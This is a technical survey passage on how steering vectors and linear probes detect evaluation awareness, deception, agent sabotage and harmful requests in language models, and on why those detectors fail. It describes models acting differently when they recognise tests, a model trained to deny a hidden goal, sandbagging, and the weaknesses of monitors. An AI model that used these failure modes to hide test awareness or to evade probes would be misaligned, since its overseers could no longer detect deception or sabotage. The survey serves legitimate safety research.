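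Donnelly and colleagues measured how well the same contrast works on different kinds of test. They trained Qwen3.5-27B to put the symbol § in its answer whenever it recognises a test, but not to mention in its written reasoning that it has recognised one. They then steered the model at six layers with the vector from the 16 pairs. The table gives the share of answers containing the symbol.

| Data | No steering | Steered towards deployment | Told it is not an evaluation |
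|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests (HarmBench) | 5.0% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| Real user chats (WildChat) | 14.8% | 0.9% | 0.2% |
| Reasoning puzzles (BBH) | 63.2% | 37.9% | 0.9% |
| Questions that invite common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 99.9% | 79.1% | 0.5% |
| Exam questions (MMLU) | 99.7% | 90.6% | 0.1% |

Steering removed almost all uses of the symbol on harmful requests and real chats, but less than half on exam questions. This may be because the contrast prompts only state who the model is talking to, whereas an exam question looks like a test whoever asks it. The symbol was already rare on harmful requests, so steering had little to remove there. The instruction worked on every data set, but this doesn't show that it removes recognition better. A model that has learned to add § during evaluations can leave it out because the instruction says this isn't an evaluation, even if the question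 still looks like a test.

Steering can also fail because of how researchers apply it. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) steered three models at a single layer and changed their ability to distinguish tests from deployment by at most 0.017 in AUROC. Steering Llama-3.1-8B at three layers reduced its AUROC from 0.676 to 0.552, while a matched random control had no such effect. The comparison uses different models, so the number of layers may not fully explain the difference. Still, it is a reason to interpret the small effects in Opus 4.5 cautiously, because Anthropic steered that model only at the middle layer. It steered Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview at all layers.

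### Suppressed mention or changed recognition

In *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Montoya, Haskins and Adams show that a model can stop mentioning tests and still act on recognising them. They trained models to use type hints more often in tests, then resampled the models' reasoning until no detected mention of testing remained. The models still used type hints more often in test prompts than in matched deployment prompts, by 7.0% in a Nemotron model and by 65.3% in a smaller Qwen3.5 model. Resampling changes the text rather than the activations, so steering might be better at removing the recognition itself. But the result shows that when a model stops mentioning tests, that alone doesn't prove it has stopped recognising them.

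Steering can also change behaviour more than it changes what the model says. The Kimi study separated vectors for recognising a situation from vectors for choosing an action, using another model trained to behave differently in tests. Adding an implicit recognition vector increased the behaviour this model was trained to show in tests, without a proportional increase in how often it mentioned the test. Talking about the test also reinforced the change in behaviour, so suppressing these mentions could alter behaviour even if recognition stayed the same.

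Anthropic used an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations, to check whether Opus 4.6 recognized tests without saying so. Anthropic applied the oracle to 50 random tokens from each response in the blackmail scenario and counted the response as aware if the oracle's output for any of them suggested a test. Subtracting the vector for testing versus conversation nearly eliminated mentions of being tested and substantially reduced unspoken awareness, but the rate of unspoken awareness remained fairly high. This weakens the premise that steering removes recognition along with mentions.

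The counting rule may overstate how much recognition remains, though. If the oracle wrongly reported awareness on 1% of tokens, and these errors were independent, it would flag

1 − 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 39%

of responses that contained no awareness at all. Donnelly and colleagues also found activation oracles unreliable. Just before the model started reasoning, their best readout predicted the § symbol with a median AUROC of only 0.63 across four data sets. An oracle can support the claim that steering reduced recognition, but the absolute rate needs a comparison with conversations that the model has no reason to regard as tests.

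Activations can also fail to predict which responses will mention testing, even when steering with the same vector increases mentions. Heidari and colleagues used a vector from the 16 pairs to score prompts in six open models. At the best layer, the scores distinguished a set of honesty tests from real chats with an AUROC above 0.7 in every model. Among the honesty tests, however, the scores hardly predicted which responses would mention testing. Their rank correlation with mentions did not exceed 0.19 at any layer, and in four of the six models it was no higher than for random directions. Pushing activations towards the evaluation side still increased mentions in the models they steered.

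### Different kinds of test

A vector that removes a model's recognition of one kind of test may leave its recognition of another. *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* distinguishes between remarks that the user is "testing my ability to follow instructions" and remarks that the user is "testing my boundaries". Under every steering condition, Qwen3-32B complied with requests 24 to 46 percentage points more often when it made the first kind of remark than when it made the second. To check whether the remarks affect compliance, the researchers inserted sentences of each kind into reasoning that hadn't mentioned testing. Ten of the 11 insertions shifted compliance in the predicted direction. Two vectors could therefore suppress the same share of these remarks but have opposite effects on safety, depending on which kind they removed.

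The § model of Donnelly and colleagues has the same limitation. Its symbol tended to appear on prompts where the original model had remarked that it was answering a test question (rank correlation 0.42), but the correlation was −0.09 for remarks about being deliberately tested. The symbol is therefore a weaker indicator of whether the model recognises deliberate testing, which matters more to safety evaluators than whether it recognises a test question.

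Format becomes a confound if every test prompt is multiple choice and every deployment prompt is a casual message. A contrast set can separate evaluation from format by presenting each question in four versions:

| | Benchmark format | Natural format |
|---|---|---|
| Framed as a test | μ₁ | μ₂ |
| Framed as real use | μ₃ | μ₄ |

The framing vector is the average of the two differences that keep the format fixed, and the format vector is the average of the two that keep the framing fixed:

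v = ½[(μ₁ − μ₃) + (μ₂ − μ₄)]

f = ½[(μ₁ − μ₂) + (μ₃ − μ₄)]

Adding the framing difference v and the format difference f gives μ₁ − μ₄, the difference between a benchmark framed as a test and a natural message framed as real use. A contrast set with only those two groups therefore yields v + f. Including all four combinations of framing and format separates v from f, but v can still depend on the phrases that state the framing. Testing v on new phrases in the same formats would show whether it represents more than those words.

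Donnelly and colleagues found a clear case of this kind of confound. On the reasoning puzzles, the vector from the 16 pairs predicted the § symbol with an AUROC of 0.93. But the prompt's first word, "Answer" or "Make", predicted it better, at 0.97. On the other three data sets, the vector's AUROC was between 0.44 and 0.49, slightly worse than chance.

An AUROC below 0.5 matters for steering because the vector gives higher scores to the wrong group. *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (2026) tests its vectors on a separate data set, which is a useful check, but plots only how far each AUROC is from 0.5, so 0.3 and 0.7 look the same. We could reverse the scores for detection, but steering with a reversed vector might push the model towards recognising a test when we meant to push it away.

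### How far to steer

Even with a perfect vector, researchers would have to choose how much of it to subtract. If activations along the vector average 4 in a test and 1 in real use, subtracting 3 would match the real-use average. Subtracting 1 would leave the average at 3, closer to the test, and subtracting 6 would take it to −2, well beyond real use. For Opus 4.5, Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, Anthropic used roughly the greatest strength that kept strange outputs negligible. This limits damage to the model, but that strength need not match the difference between testing and real use.

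Setting the component to its average in deployment, as in affine editing, would give steering a target, but it would require real conversations as reference data. Anthropic has some evidence of how often evaluation awareness occurs in real use. For Mythos Preview, it used a tool that describes activations in words and found signs of unspoken evaluation awareness in seven of about 2,700 turns from internal coding sessions (roughly 0.3%). In the audits, 7.6% of turns showed evaluation awareness, most of it unspoken.

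Those sessions support the assumption that the model rarely suspects a test during ordinary coding. They are weaker evidence about real conversations involving weapons or fraud, where Anthropic notes that suspicion could be more common. Coding sessions also differ from a blackmail scenario in topic and format, and their average activation would reflect those differences, so using it as the target could change much more than whether the model recognises a test. A better reference set would contain real conversations with similar stakes, but these are rare, and labelling them would require knowing whether the model suspected a test.

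A model that noticed a steering vector would have a new reason to suspect a test, even if the vector had cancelled the effect of every cue in the prompt. Fonseca Rivera and Africa had to train models to report added vectors, so their results don't show that Claude notices them.

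## Deception probes and the examples they are trained on

Deception probes, like vectors for evaluation awareness, depend on which prompts researchers contrast. Much recent work on these probes starts from the method in *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2025).

### Training on honest and dishonest instructions

Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, describe how to train a deception probe with two contrasting prompts. One prompt tells the model to pretend to be an honest person making statements about the world, and the other tells it to pretend to be a deceptive one. The researchers insert the same simple factual statement, such as one about blue whales, as the model's reply to both prompts. They record the activation at each token of the reply except the last five, and train a logistic regression to tell which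 prompt preceded the reply. Leaving out the last five tokens stops the probe from detecting whether the finished statement is true.

Because the two replies are identical, any difference between their activations comes from the instruction. This difference is meant to represent an intention to deceive. The probe detected strategic deception that it hadn't seen in training, such as concealing insider trading or deliberately doing badly on a safety evaluation, with an AUROC between 0.96 and 0.999.

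How well a deception probe transfers can depend on whether the honest and deceptive test examples differ in their prompts or in their answers. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) trained five instruction-pair probes. Four scored above 0.95 on a test that resembles the training data, in which the prompts differ but the answers are identical. On a role-playing test in which the answers differ, the best probe scored 0.706. Model size may also matter, since Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reached 0.964 on role-playing with Llama 3.3 70B.

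### What the 70.6% measures

Natarajan and colleagues tested the probe built from the default instruction pair on ten deception data sets with Gemma 2 9B. Its AUROC averaged 0.689 and ranged from 0.374 to 0.984. Probes trained directly on each data set scored at least 0.993 on nine of the ten, so the activations contained the information that the default probe missed.

To find out which choices matter, they trained 2,000 probes and calculated how much of the variance in AUROC each choice explained:

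| Choice | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction pair | 70.6% | 71.0% |
| Layer | 2.7% | 5.8% |
| Set of facts | 2.5% | 4.5% |
| Tokens included | 0.6% | 0.3% |

These percentages describe differences among the probes in the study, so they depend on which options the study included. For example, if the choice of instruction pair moves AUROC up or down by 0.10 and the choice of layer moves it by 0.02, the variances are 0.0100 and 0.0004, and the instruction pair accounts for 96% of the total. If the study had included only instruction pairs that move AUROC by 0.02, their share would have been 50%, even though the layer's effect would be the same. Natarajan and colleagues wrote dozens of instruction pairs but compared only three layers.

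The set of facts has a small share, 2.5%, partly because each fact appears under both instructions, so its content cancels out. Content could still matter in training sets where the honest and deceptive replies differ.

The instruction pair that did best on a small validation set raised the average AUROC from 0.689 to 0.721. Choosing the best pair separately for each data set raised it to 0.797, a gain of 0.108. These pairs targeted particular kinds of deception, such as bluffing, concealment or lying under pressure. But the researchers chose and scored each pair on the same examples, which favours pairs that did well by chance. With about 200 examples, an AUROC near 0.7 has a standard error of about 0.04. If 16 equally good probes had independent errors of that size, the highest score would be about 0.07 too high on average. The real probes' scores are correlated, so the inflation should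 be smaller.

Two checks suggest that part of the gain is real. When Natarajan and colleagues split each data set in half, the best probe on one half was also the best on the other 45% of the time, compared with the 6% expected by chance. They also generated data for 16 known types of deception. The probe trained for the matching type beat the default in 12 of the 16 cases, but it was among the top three probes in only eight.

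The largest gain, from 0.374 to 0.697, came on questions that pressured the model to lie about facts. Since 0.374 is below chance, reversing the default probe's scores would have given 0.626, so most of the gain came from correcting the direction of the scores. In one example, the prompt told the model to act as a Boeing spokesperson and protect the company's reputation. The model answered a question about the 737 MAX truthfully, but the default probe flagged the answer as deceptive. Natarajan and colleagues suggest that the probe may score truthful answers as deceptive when the model's role calls for a lie.

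### Obedience as a confound

von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, tested this kind of confusion directly. They had three models answer factual questions, once as a helpful assistant and once as a character who denies the facts, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. In this comparison the system prompt gives the label away. They therefore ran a second test with both answers placed after the character's prompt, where the true answer is the one that is out of character.

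In a third test, only the false answers followed the instructions. For example, one instruction was to give 7 + 6 in square brackets, and the answers were "(13)" and "[11]". The table shows how well four probes ranked true answers above false ones in Llama 3.3 70B.

| Training data | Different prompts | Same character prompt | Obedience test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest and dishonest instructions | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
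| Simple true and false statements | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.105 |
| True and false replies to the same prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
| Simple statements, plus prompts demanding false answers | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

The third probe had by far the most training data, with 129,776 replies, but did worst on the obedience test. Size alone doesn't help if the true answers are also the obedient ones throughout the training set. The fourth probe's training data avoided this problem by including questions where following the prompt means giving the wrong answer, with both possible answers labelled by whether they are true. Its perfect score on the obedience test is therefore unsurprising. Its 0.976 on the characters is better evidence, because none of them were in its training data.

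The study labels a flat-earther's claims as lies because they contradict the model's default answers. A developer who doesn't want harmless role-play flagged would need different labels and probably a different probe.

### The ally and the rival

Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, studied the same problem in a game simple enough to analyse exactly. The system prompt tells the model a secret bit, either 0 or 1. A user who claims to be an ally or a rival then asks for it. The model should tell an ally the truth and give a rival the opposite:

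| User | Secret bit | Answer the game requires |
|---|---|---|
| Ally | 1 | 1 |
| Ally | 0 | 0 |
| Rival | 1 | 0 |
| Rival | 0 | 1 |

The model replies with a letter, using a code that changes on every trial (for example, K for 1 and L for 0), so a probe can't succeed by detecting which letter comes next.

Suppose we train a truth probe only on ally trials, because those are the ones where we trust the model. The secret bit and the required answer are equal on every ally trial, so training a probe to predict either one is the same calculation and gives the same weights. Testing on more ally trials cannot show which of the two the probe reads. Jayabahu calls this *perfect aliasing*.

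On rival trials the two labels are opposites, which fixes how the probe's two scores are related. Take any pair of rival trials, one with bit 1 and one with bit 0. The pair counts towards the AUROC for truth if the bit-1 trial scores higher, and towards the AUROC for the required answer if the bit-0 trial does. Ties count as half for each, so

AUROC(required answer) = 1 − AUROC(truth)

For example, suppose two rival trials with bit 1 score 0.2 and 0.6, and two with bit 0 score 0.5 and 0.9. The bit-1 trial scores higher in only one of the four pairs, so the probe's AUROC is 0.25 for truth and 0.75 for the required answer. An AUROC near 0 for truth therefore means that the probe predicts the required answer almost perfectly, not that the model has stopped representing the truth.

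A toy model with two coordinates shows what decides the result. Let the first coordinate be t, which is +1 or −1 depending on the secret bit. Let the second be k times a, where a is +1 or −1 depending on the required answer and k is the strength of that signal. On ally trials a equals t, so the difference in means between bit 1 and bit 0 is (2, 2k). On rival trials a equals −t, and the score along this direction is

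2t − 2k²t = 2(1 − k²)t

The probe ranks rival trials correctly if k is below 1 and all in reverse if k is above 1. It ranks ally trials perfectly in both cases. Training on equal numbers of ally and rival trials cancels the second coordinate. This leaves the direction (2, 0), so the probe's score depends only on the bit.

Jayabahu found both outcomes at the last layer of real models. The first row of the table averages three training runs.

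| Model | False answers to rivals | Probe trained on ally trials | Probe trained on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B, rewarded for deceiving rivals | 100% | 0.006 | 1.000 |
| Gemma-2-9B, instructed to deceive rivals | 80% | 0.015 | 1.000 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, rewarded | 47% | 0.815 | 1.000 |
| Mistral-7B, rewarded | 54% | 0.969 | 1.000 |

The last two models had learned to give every rival the same answer, which is false about half the time. Their answers to rivals therefore contain no reversed copy of the bit, which may be why the ally probe still detected the truth. In the models where the ally probe reversed at the last layer, it had worked perfectly at some earlier layers. The toy model would explain this if the signal for the answer grows stronger as the model gets closer to producing it.

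Jayabahu points out several limits:

- The game is artificial and each answer is a single token.
- The probe trained on both kinds of trial had about 700 examples and the ally probe about 350. Jayabahu didn't run a comparison with equal numbers, so some of the gain may come from the extra data.
- The prompt states the bit, so the better probe may read a stored copy of the prompt instead of anything that the model worked out.
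- Training on both kinds requires labelled examples of the model deceiving someone, which a developer may not have.

To address the third limit, Jayabahu made the model infer the bit by comparing two quantities. In Gemma-2-9B, a probe could read a stated bit by layer 4, but it could not read an inferred bit up to layer 16 and reached an AUROC of 1.000 only in later layers. This is evidence against simple copying. However, these models deceived rivals because a prompt told them to, and three attempts to use reward to train a model to lie about an inferred bit failed.

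### How often the instruction matches the lie

Instruction pairs have a similar ambiguity, and Jayabahu gives a formula for its size. Suppose a model answers for itself under both instructions, in situations where the deceptive one calls for a lie. Let d₁ be how often it lies under the honest instruction and d₂ how often it lies under the deceptive one. The labels "told to deceive" and "lied" then agree on a share

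½[(1 − d₁) + d₂]

of the examples. For one Llama model, d₁ was 11.8% and d₂ was 68.8%, so the labels agreed 78.5% of the time. The other 21.5% could show which label a probe follows. For a Gemma model that always obeyed, the labels agreed on every example, and nothing in the data could separate lying from following a deceptive instruction.

The formula doesn't fix the original method, in which researchers write the replies and the model itself never lies. In one control, Jayabahu inserted replies that didn't state the bit, so none of them could be false. Probes still distinguished the two instructions, with an AUROC of at least 0.989 when training and test examples came from the same games, and between 0.66 and 0.95 when both the games and the wording were new. A high score on instruction pairs is therefore weak evidence that a probe detects lies.

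### Frozen and refitted probes

When researchers compare prompts or versions of a model, they can train a new probe for each condition (refitting) or use one probe throughout (freezing). Jayabahu tried both on Llama-3.1-8B, using 15 wordings of the instruction to lie to rivals. Jayabahu trained the frozen probe on one wording and used the other 14 for testing.

Across the 14 wordings, probes refitted on ally trials scored from 0.080 to 1.000 on rival trials, while the frozen probe scored from 0.875 to 1.000. For the wording with the largest gap, the refitted probe scored 0.080 and the frozen one 0.986 on the same rival trials, though both had been perfect on held-out ally trials. The model's weights and the test activations were identical, so the gap came entirely from the choice of probe, even though the low refitted scores might suggest that some wordings make the model hide the truth.

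Freezing a probe isn't always better than refitting it. In one Gemma model, probes trained on stated bits and then frozen scored as low as 0.282 on inferred bits, while probes refitted on inferred bits reached 1.000. A frozen probe can score low because the information is now encoded along a different direction, and a refitted probe can score low because training picked the wrong label. Reporting both scores helps distinguish these cases.

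### A larger and more varied training set

The strongest evidence that better data can fix deception probes comes from *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026). The paper introduces FIBS (Falsehoods in Broad Settings), a set of 163,016 conversations built for probes that detect statements the model believes are false. Each falsehood in the training data contradicts a well-known fact or something earlier in the conversation, so the labels apply to any competent model.

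About three quarters of the examples add a question about an earlier answer, such as "Did you answer accurately?":

| Earlier answer | Final reply | Label of the final reply |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | Yes | Honest |
| Honest | No | Falsehood |
| Deceptive | Yes | Falsehood |
| Deceptive | No | Honest |

If the four kinds of example are equally common, neither the word "yes" nor the honesty of the earlier answer predicts the label on its own. A probe has to use something that depends on both, such as whether the model represents its final reply as false. Balancing the four kinds is the same remedy as training on both ally and rival trials.

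The remaining examples include deception games, models under pressure to lie, and assistants that misreport what their tools returned. Hollinsworth and colleagues drew on 28 sources and tasks, which they call families, and took at most 8,000 examples from each. They balanced the labels, controlled for conversation length, and estimate that 0.74% of the labels are wrong.

To monitor an agent, they add a question after each of its actions, such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" They score the conversation once with the answer "No" and once with "Yes", and use the difference between the two scores. Anything in the conversation that raises both scores equally cancels out, so this works like centering on a mean specific to that conversation.

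In the main tests, agents worked on ordinary computer tasks, and some agents also had instructions to carry out a hidden harmful task. On the SHADE-Arena benchmark, the best probe had an AUROC of 0.987, compared with 0.977 for the best text monitor, a language model that reads the agent's actions. On BashArena, the figures were 0.980 and 0.976.

The difference was larger at a strict threshold. At a 1% false-positive rate, the best probe caught more of the steps after sabotage began than the main text monitor did, for each of the three largest agents on both benchmarks. For Qwen3.5-397B, it caught 25 to 28 percentage points more. The thresholds were set on the test data, so these results don't show how well a threshold set beforehand on ordinary traffic would work.

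The text monitors also weren't given the agent's private reasoning or its system prompt, which contained the instruction to sabotage. The agent's activations could reflect that instruction. But steps before the sabotage began counted as harmless, and for Qwen on SHADE-Arena they made up 5,875 of the 16,896 harmless steps. A detector that recognised only the instruction would score these steps the same as the sabotage. It would have an AUROC of about 0.83 and couldn't catch any sabotage without also flagging more than a third of the harmless steps. The instruction may have helped the probes, but it can't alone explain their results at a 1% false positive rate.

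### What more data changed

Probe performance on SHADE-Arena kept rising up to the full training set of about 153,000 examples. The gain from increasing the set from 39,000 examples to the full size was usually small because the scores were already high. In Qwen, this increase raised the AUROC of a linear probe by 0.003 and that of a small transformer probe by 0.010. The largest gain was 0.175, for a small neural network probe on Kimi K3's activations.

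Variety in the training data helped less than the description of the data set suggests. With the number of examples fixed at 39,000, using 28 families instead of 14 changed the average AUROC by at most 0.005. With 6,000 examples, several probes scored up to about 0.05 higher when trained on more than one family. However, 19 of the 28 families use the added-question design, so they may be less varied than their number implies. Hollinsworth and colleagues didn't train probes on the same amount of data without that design, so it is unclear how much of the probes' success comes from it.

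Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, used much smaller sets of 100 to 3,000 replies per model. Their probes kept improving with probe size on kinds of lie that were absent from training, but reading more of the model's layers didn't always help.

Hollinsworth and colleagues also tested falsehoods that no text monitor could catch. They trained a model to promote a fictional company called Bird Labs to business customers only, and to deny having this goal. The denial is therefore false when the user is a business customer and true when the user is on the free tier. A probe separated the model's denials of this goal from its honest denials of other goals with an AUROC of 0.997 for business customers and 0.745 for free users. But across eight models with hidden goals, a simpler method did about as well. The researchers asked whether the model had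 answered truthfully and compared the probabilities of "No" and "Yes". This method had a median AUROC of 0.913, against 0.908 for the probe.

*The Geometry of Lies* (2026) found that, with identical wording, a direction meant to capture the model's knowledge separated lies from honest denials in Llama and Mistral, but only barely in Qwen and not in Gemma.

### One direction or several

A deception probe may fail on a new kind of lie either because its training data didn't isolate the model's general direction for deception, or because different kinds of deception use different directions. More varied data could recover a general direction, but if there are several directions, a monitor needs examples of each kind of lie it has to catch.

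Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, found evidence for both in Llama 3.3 70B. Probes trained on one kind of truth, such as logical, ethical or fictional, worked on the others, but had an AUROC of only about 0.55 on sycophantic lies, in which the model changes its answer to agree with the user. A single probe trained on all of these kinds, including sycophancy, did well on each.

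The joint probe could have succeeded even if the model has no single deception direction. Suppose one kind of lie shifts activations by (2, 0) and another by (0, 2). The shifts are perpendicular, but a probe along (1, 1) detects both equally well. With thousands of dimensions, such a combined direction will usually exist for a handful of kinds of lie. Training on all kinds but one and testing on the one left out is more informative, because there is no reason to expect a combined direction to detect a kind of lie it wasn't built from.

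A low cosine between two probes isn't good evidence of separate directions either. Ying and colleagues compared probes with weights w₁ and w₂ using

w₁ᵀΣw₂ / √(w₁ᵀΣw₁ · w₂ᵀΣw₂)

where Σ is the covariance of the test data. This is the correlation between the two probes' scores on that data. It explained 98% of the variation in how well probes transferred, while the ordinary cosine explained 56%. Two probes can point in quite different directions and still give similar scores, if they differ mainly along directions in which the activations hardly vary.

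Ying and colleagues then removed four directions that worked for every kind of truth. New probes trained on one kind could still classify it accurately, but their accuracy on the other kinds fell towards chance. Activations therefore contain both general and specific directions. The specific ones were better for steering the model towards correct answers, while steering along a general one made its answers slightly worse. The model may not use the general direction, even though a probe can read it.

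Other evidence for a single deception direction is weaker than it looks. In *Rift*, Nyoma (2026) reports perfect transfer between lies about geography, science and history. But the test used only 12 facts per subject and the same role-play prompt for every lie, and Nyoma warns that the probe may have learned the prompt. The evidence for many directions is also limited. Natarajan and colleagues wrote 16 deception prompts, but the resulting probes fell into four groups with similar scores, so the prompts don't correspond to 16 separate directions.

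For plain falsehoods, poor training data looks like the better explanation. The fourth probe that von Klinski and colleagues tested was trained only on elementary facts, and it worked on characters that were not in its training data once that data separated truth from obedience. The FIBS probes also transferred from mostly simple conversations to sabotage by agents. But the added question turns every kind of misconduct into the same lie, a false "No" about what the model has just done. A probe could therefore succeed by using a direction for that one lie, even if sabotage, flattery and concealment have little else in common.

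Sycophancy provides the strongest evidence for separate directions. Probes trained on factual kinds of truth reached an AUROC of 0.74 on sycophantic lies in the base version of Llama 70B, but only 0.62 in the chat version. Chat training thus seems to make the model represent sycophantic lies less like other falsehoods, so a probe built on one version of a model may miss them in the next.

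## Domain shift between reference data and use

*Domain shift* is a difference between the distribution that supplied the reference data and the one in which developers use the result. For example, engineers might train a deception probe on trivia questions and then run it on customer-service conversations. Four things can change, and in the customer-service alarm each one undermines a different choice of reference data:

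| What changes | What it undermines | What can repair it |
|---|---|---|
| The mean of all activations | Location, and any threshold that depends on it | A new mean or a new threshold |
| The spread of activations | Scale and threshold | A new covariance, then a new threshold |
| The concept's own direction | Contrast | New labelled examples |
| The share of positive cases | Calibration, because it changes how many alarms are correct | A new threshold |

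Engineers can use unlabelled traffic to detect a change in the mean or spread, but not a change in the concept's direction, because rare deceptive answers barely affect the mean or covariance of all traffic.

The same shift can affect one probe much more than another. In the two-coordinate example, suppose new traffic raises the first coordinate by 10. Scores along the plain difference in means, (2, 1), rise by one standard deviation, while scores along the Fisher direction, (0.02, 1), rise by only about 0.2 standard deviations. If the second coordinate rises by 1 instead, the plain scores hardly move and the Fisher scores rise by almost one standard deviation. Using a covariance therefore makes a probe less sensitive to shifts along directions in which the reference data varied widely, but not to other shifts.

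### Thresholds and rare positives

Suppose the scores of honest answers follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A threshold of 2.33 then falsely flags 1% of honest answers. If the scores of deceptive answers have the same spread and a mean of 3, the same threshold catches 75% of them. The table shows the effect of shifting both distributions by the same amount while the threshold stays at 2.33.

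| Shift in all scores | False alarms | Deceptive answers caught | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Down by 1 | 0.04% | 37% | 0.98 |
| None | 1% | 75% | 0.98 |
| Up by 1 | 9.2% | 95% | 0.98 |

AUROC stays the same because the groups are as far apart as before. Operators will notice a ninefold rise in false alarms, but they may mistake a fall in alarms for an improvement. A change in spread has a similar effect. If the standard deviation of honest scores grows by half, false alarms rise to 6%.

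A new threshold fixes all of these cases. Engineers can set it to flag the top-scoring 1% of recent unlabelled traffic, as long as deception is rare. If 5% of the traffic were deceptive, almost everything flagged would be deceptive, but the threshold would catch only a fifth of all deceptive answers.

The fraction of alarms that are correct also depends on how common deception is. Suppose 1,000 of a million answers are deceptive. Without any shift, the alarm catches 750 of them and raises 9,990 false alarms, so 7% of alarms are correct. After the upward shift, only 1% are correct. In a test set that is half deceptive, 99% of the original alarms would be correct with the same error rates. For the million answers, raising the threshold to cut the false alarm rate to 0.1% would make 32% of alarms correct, but would catch only 46% of the deceptive answers.

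### Short training prompts and long inputs

Google DeepMind's cyberattack probes for Gemini show how much a change in prompt length can matter. Kramár and colleagues trained them on 3,175 examples, of which only 41 had several turns and none were long. The ordinary training traffic came from a different Google product than the test traffic. The traffic used to set thresholds contained no coding requests, while the short test traffic consisted entirely of them. For the long tests, the researchers surrounded requests with software code, producing benign prompts that averaged more than 900,000 tokens. The short attack prompts had fewer than 10,000.

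A probe that averages token scores should fail when a harmful request is a small part of a very long prompt. Suppose the request has 100 tokens that score 10 each, and all other tokens score −1. The average is 0.1 in a prompt of 1,000 tokens but almost −1 in a prompt of 900,000. An attention probe takes a weighted average with learned weights, but it still averages over the whole prompt.

Kramár and colleagues tried two main alternatives. MultiMax has several scoring functions, called heads, and adds up each head's highest token score. The rolling-mean probe takes a weighted average over every window of ten consecutive tokens and keeps the highest. The main results were:

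| Probe | Long training data | Long attacks missed | False alarms on long benign prompts | Multi-turn attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, plain average | No | 99.1% | 0.5% | 63.3% |
| Attention | No | 87.9% | 0.0% | 35.9% |
| Attention | Yes | 1.3% | 1.2% | 29.3% |
| Rolling mean with attention | No | 3.0% | 1.2% | 26.3% |
| MultiMax, 20 heads | No | 0.0% | 82.1% | 20.9% |

The MultiMax result shows the opposite problem to dilution, with false alarms becoming more likely as prompts get longer. If each harmless token independently has a one-in-a-million chance of exceeding the threshold, a 1,000-token prompt has a 0.1% chance of triggering a false alarm, and a 900,000-token prompt has a 59% chance. The rolling mean reduces this risk because one high-scoring token rarely raises the average of a whole window above the threshold.

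The attention probe trained on short prompts missed most long attacks but raised no false alarms on long benign prompts. A downward shift in all scores would produce this pattern. The thresholds came from short prompts, so a separate threshold for long ones might have caught some of the missed attacks. The error rates don't show how many, because a misplaced threshold and poor ranking can both cause misses. Reporting AUROC on the long prompts would separate the two.

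Training on long prompts worked but cost 22 times as much as training on short ones. The rolling-mean probe, which was not trained on long prompts, had a weighted error of 2.64% over all the test sets, compared with 2.38% for the attention probe trained on long prompts and 3.53% for the one trained on short prompts. It still missed a quarter of multi-turn attacks, and no method was best on every data set. Kramár and colleagues conclude that a probe needs both a suitable architecture and varied training data, though this comparison isolates only the effect of training on long prompts.

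Passing the 8% of prompts with the least certain probe scores to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower error than using the probe or Gemini 2.5 Flash alone, although the margins of uncertainty were wide. These findings informed the probes that run in Gemini. Kramár and colleagues chose the rolling-mean probe for their further experiments, but don't say that the probes in production use the same design.

### Learning the wording or the source

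Longer prompts mostly change how token scores combine, but a new data set can also change which direction separates the groups. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes to separate harmful requests from ordinary ones and reached at least 98% accuracy on new examples from the same data sets. On other data sets, the probes missed most harmful requests. One probe on Llama 3.1 8B fell from 99.4% accuracy to 7.5% on HarmBench, which contains only harmful requests.

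A misplaced threshold could explain some of that fall, so a second experiment is more informative. Wang and colleagues rewrote harmful requests as harmless ones with the same grammar and length, for example by changing "bomb" to "bread". The probes still flagged 63% to 92% of the rewritten requests as harmful. After the researchers paraphrased them, the probes classified 83% to 100% correctly. The probes had therefore learned how the harmful requests were phrased. They also flagged 40% to 80% of innocent questions with alarming words, such as "How to kill a Python process". A new threshold would not fix this, but training on harmless requests with the same phrasing and vocabulary might.

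Even when its training set is varied, a probe can learn to recognise which data set an example came from. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) combined 18 data sets, many of which contained only malicious or only benign prompts, so knowing the data set was often enough to predict the label. A separate classifier could identify the data set from sparse autoencoder features with 96.6% accuracy.

Fomin then trained probes on all the data sets but one and tested them on the one left out. For Llama 3.1 8B, AUROC was 0.996 under ordinary cross-validation, which mixes all the sources, and 0.912 when each data set was left out in turn. Across four models, AUROC fell by between 8.0 and 16.5 points. The leave-one-out AUROCs pool scores from a different probe for each data set, so they also fall if one probe gives higher scores overall than another. But a gap of 12.5 points remained on five data sets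 that contained both kinds of prompt. Reweighting the examples and removing directions that identify the data set didn't close the gap.

Changing the activations can help a little. David and Fomin (2026), in *Prompted to Discriminate*, added a short instruction after each prompt to classify the input, and read the activation at the end of that instruction. This raised AUROC on held-out data sets by up to about 4 points on average. In Llama and Gemma, asking for the meaningless labels "A" and "B" worked as well as asking for "malicious" and "benign". In Gemma, the instruction also made the directions for malicious prompts from different sources more similar, and probes trained on some sources and tested on another improved from 0.74 to 0.93.

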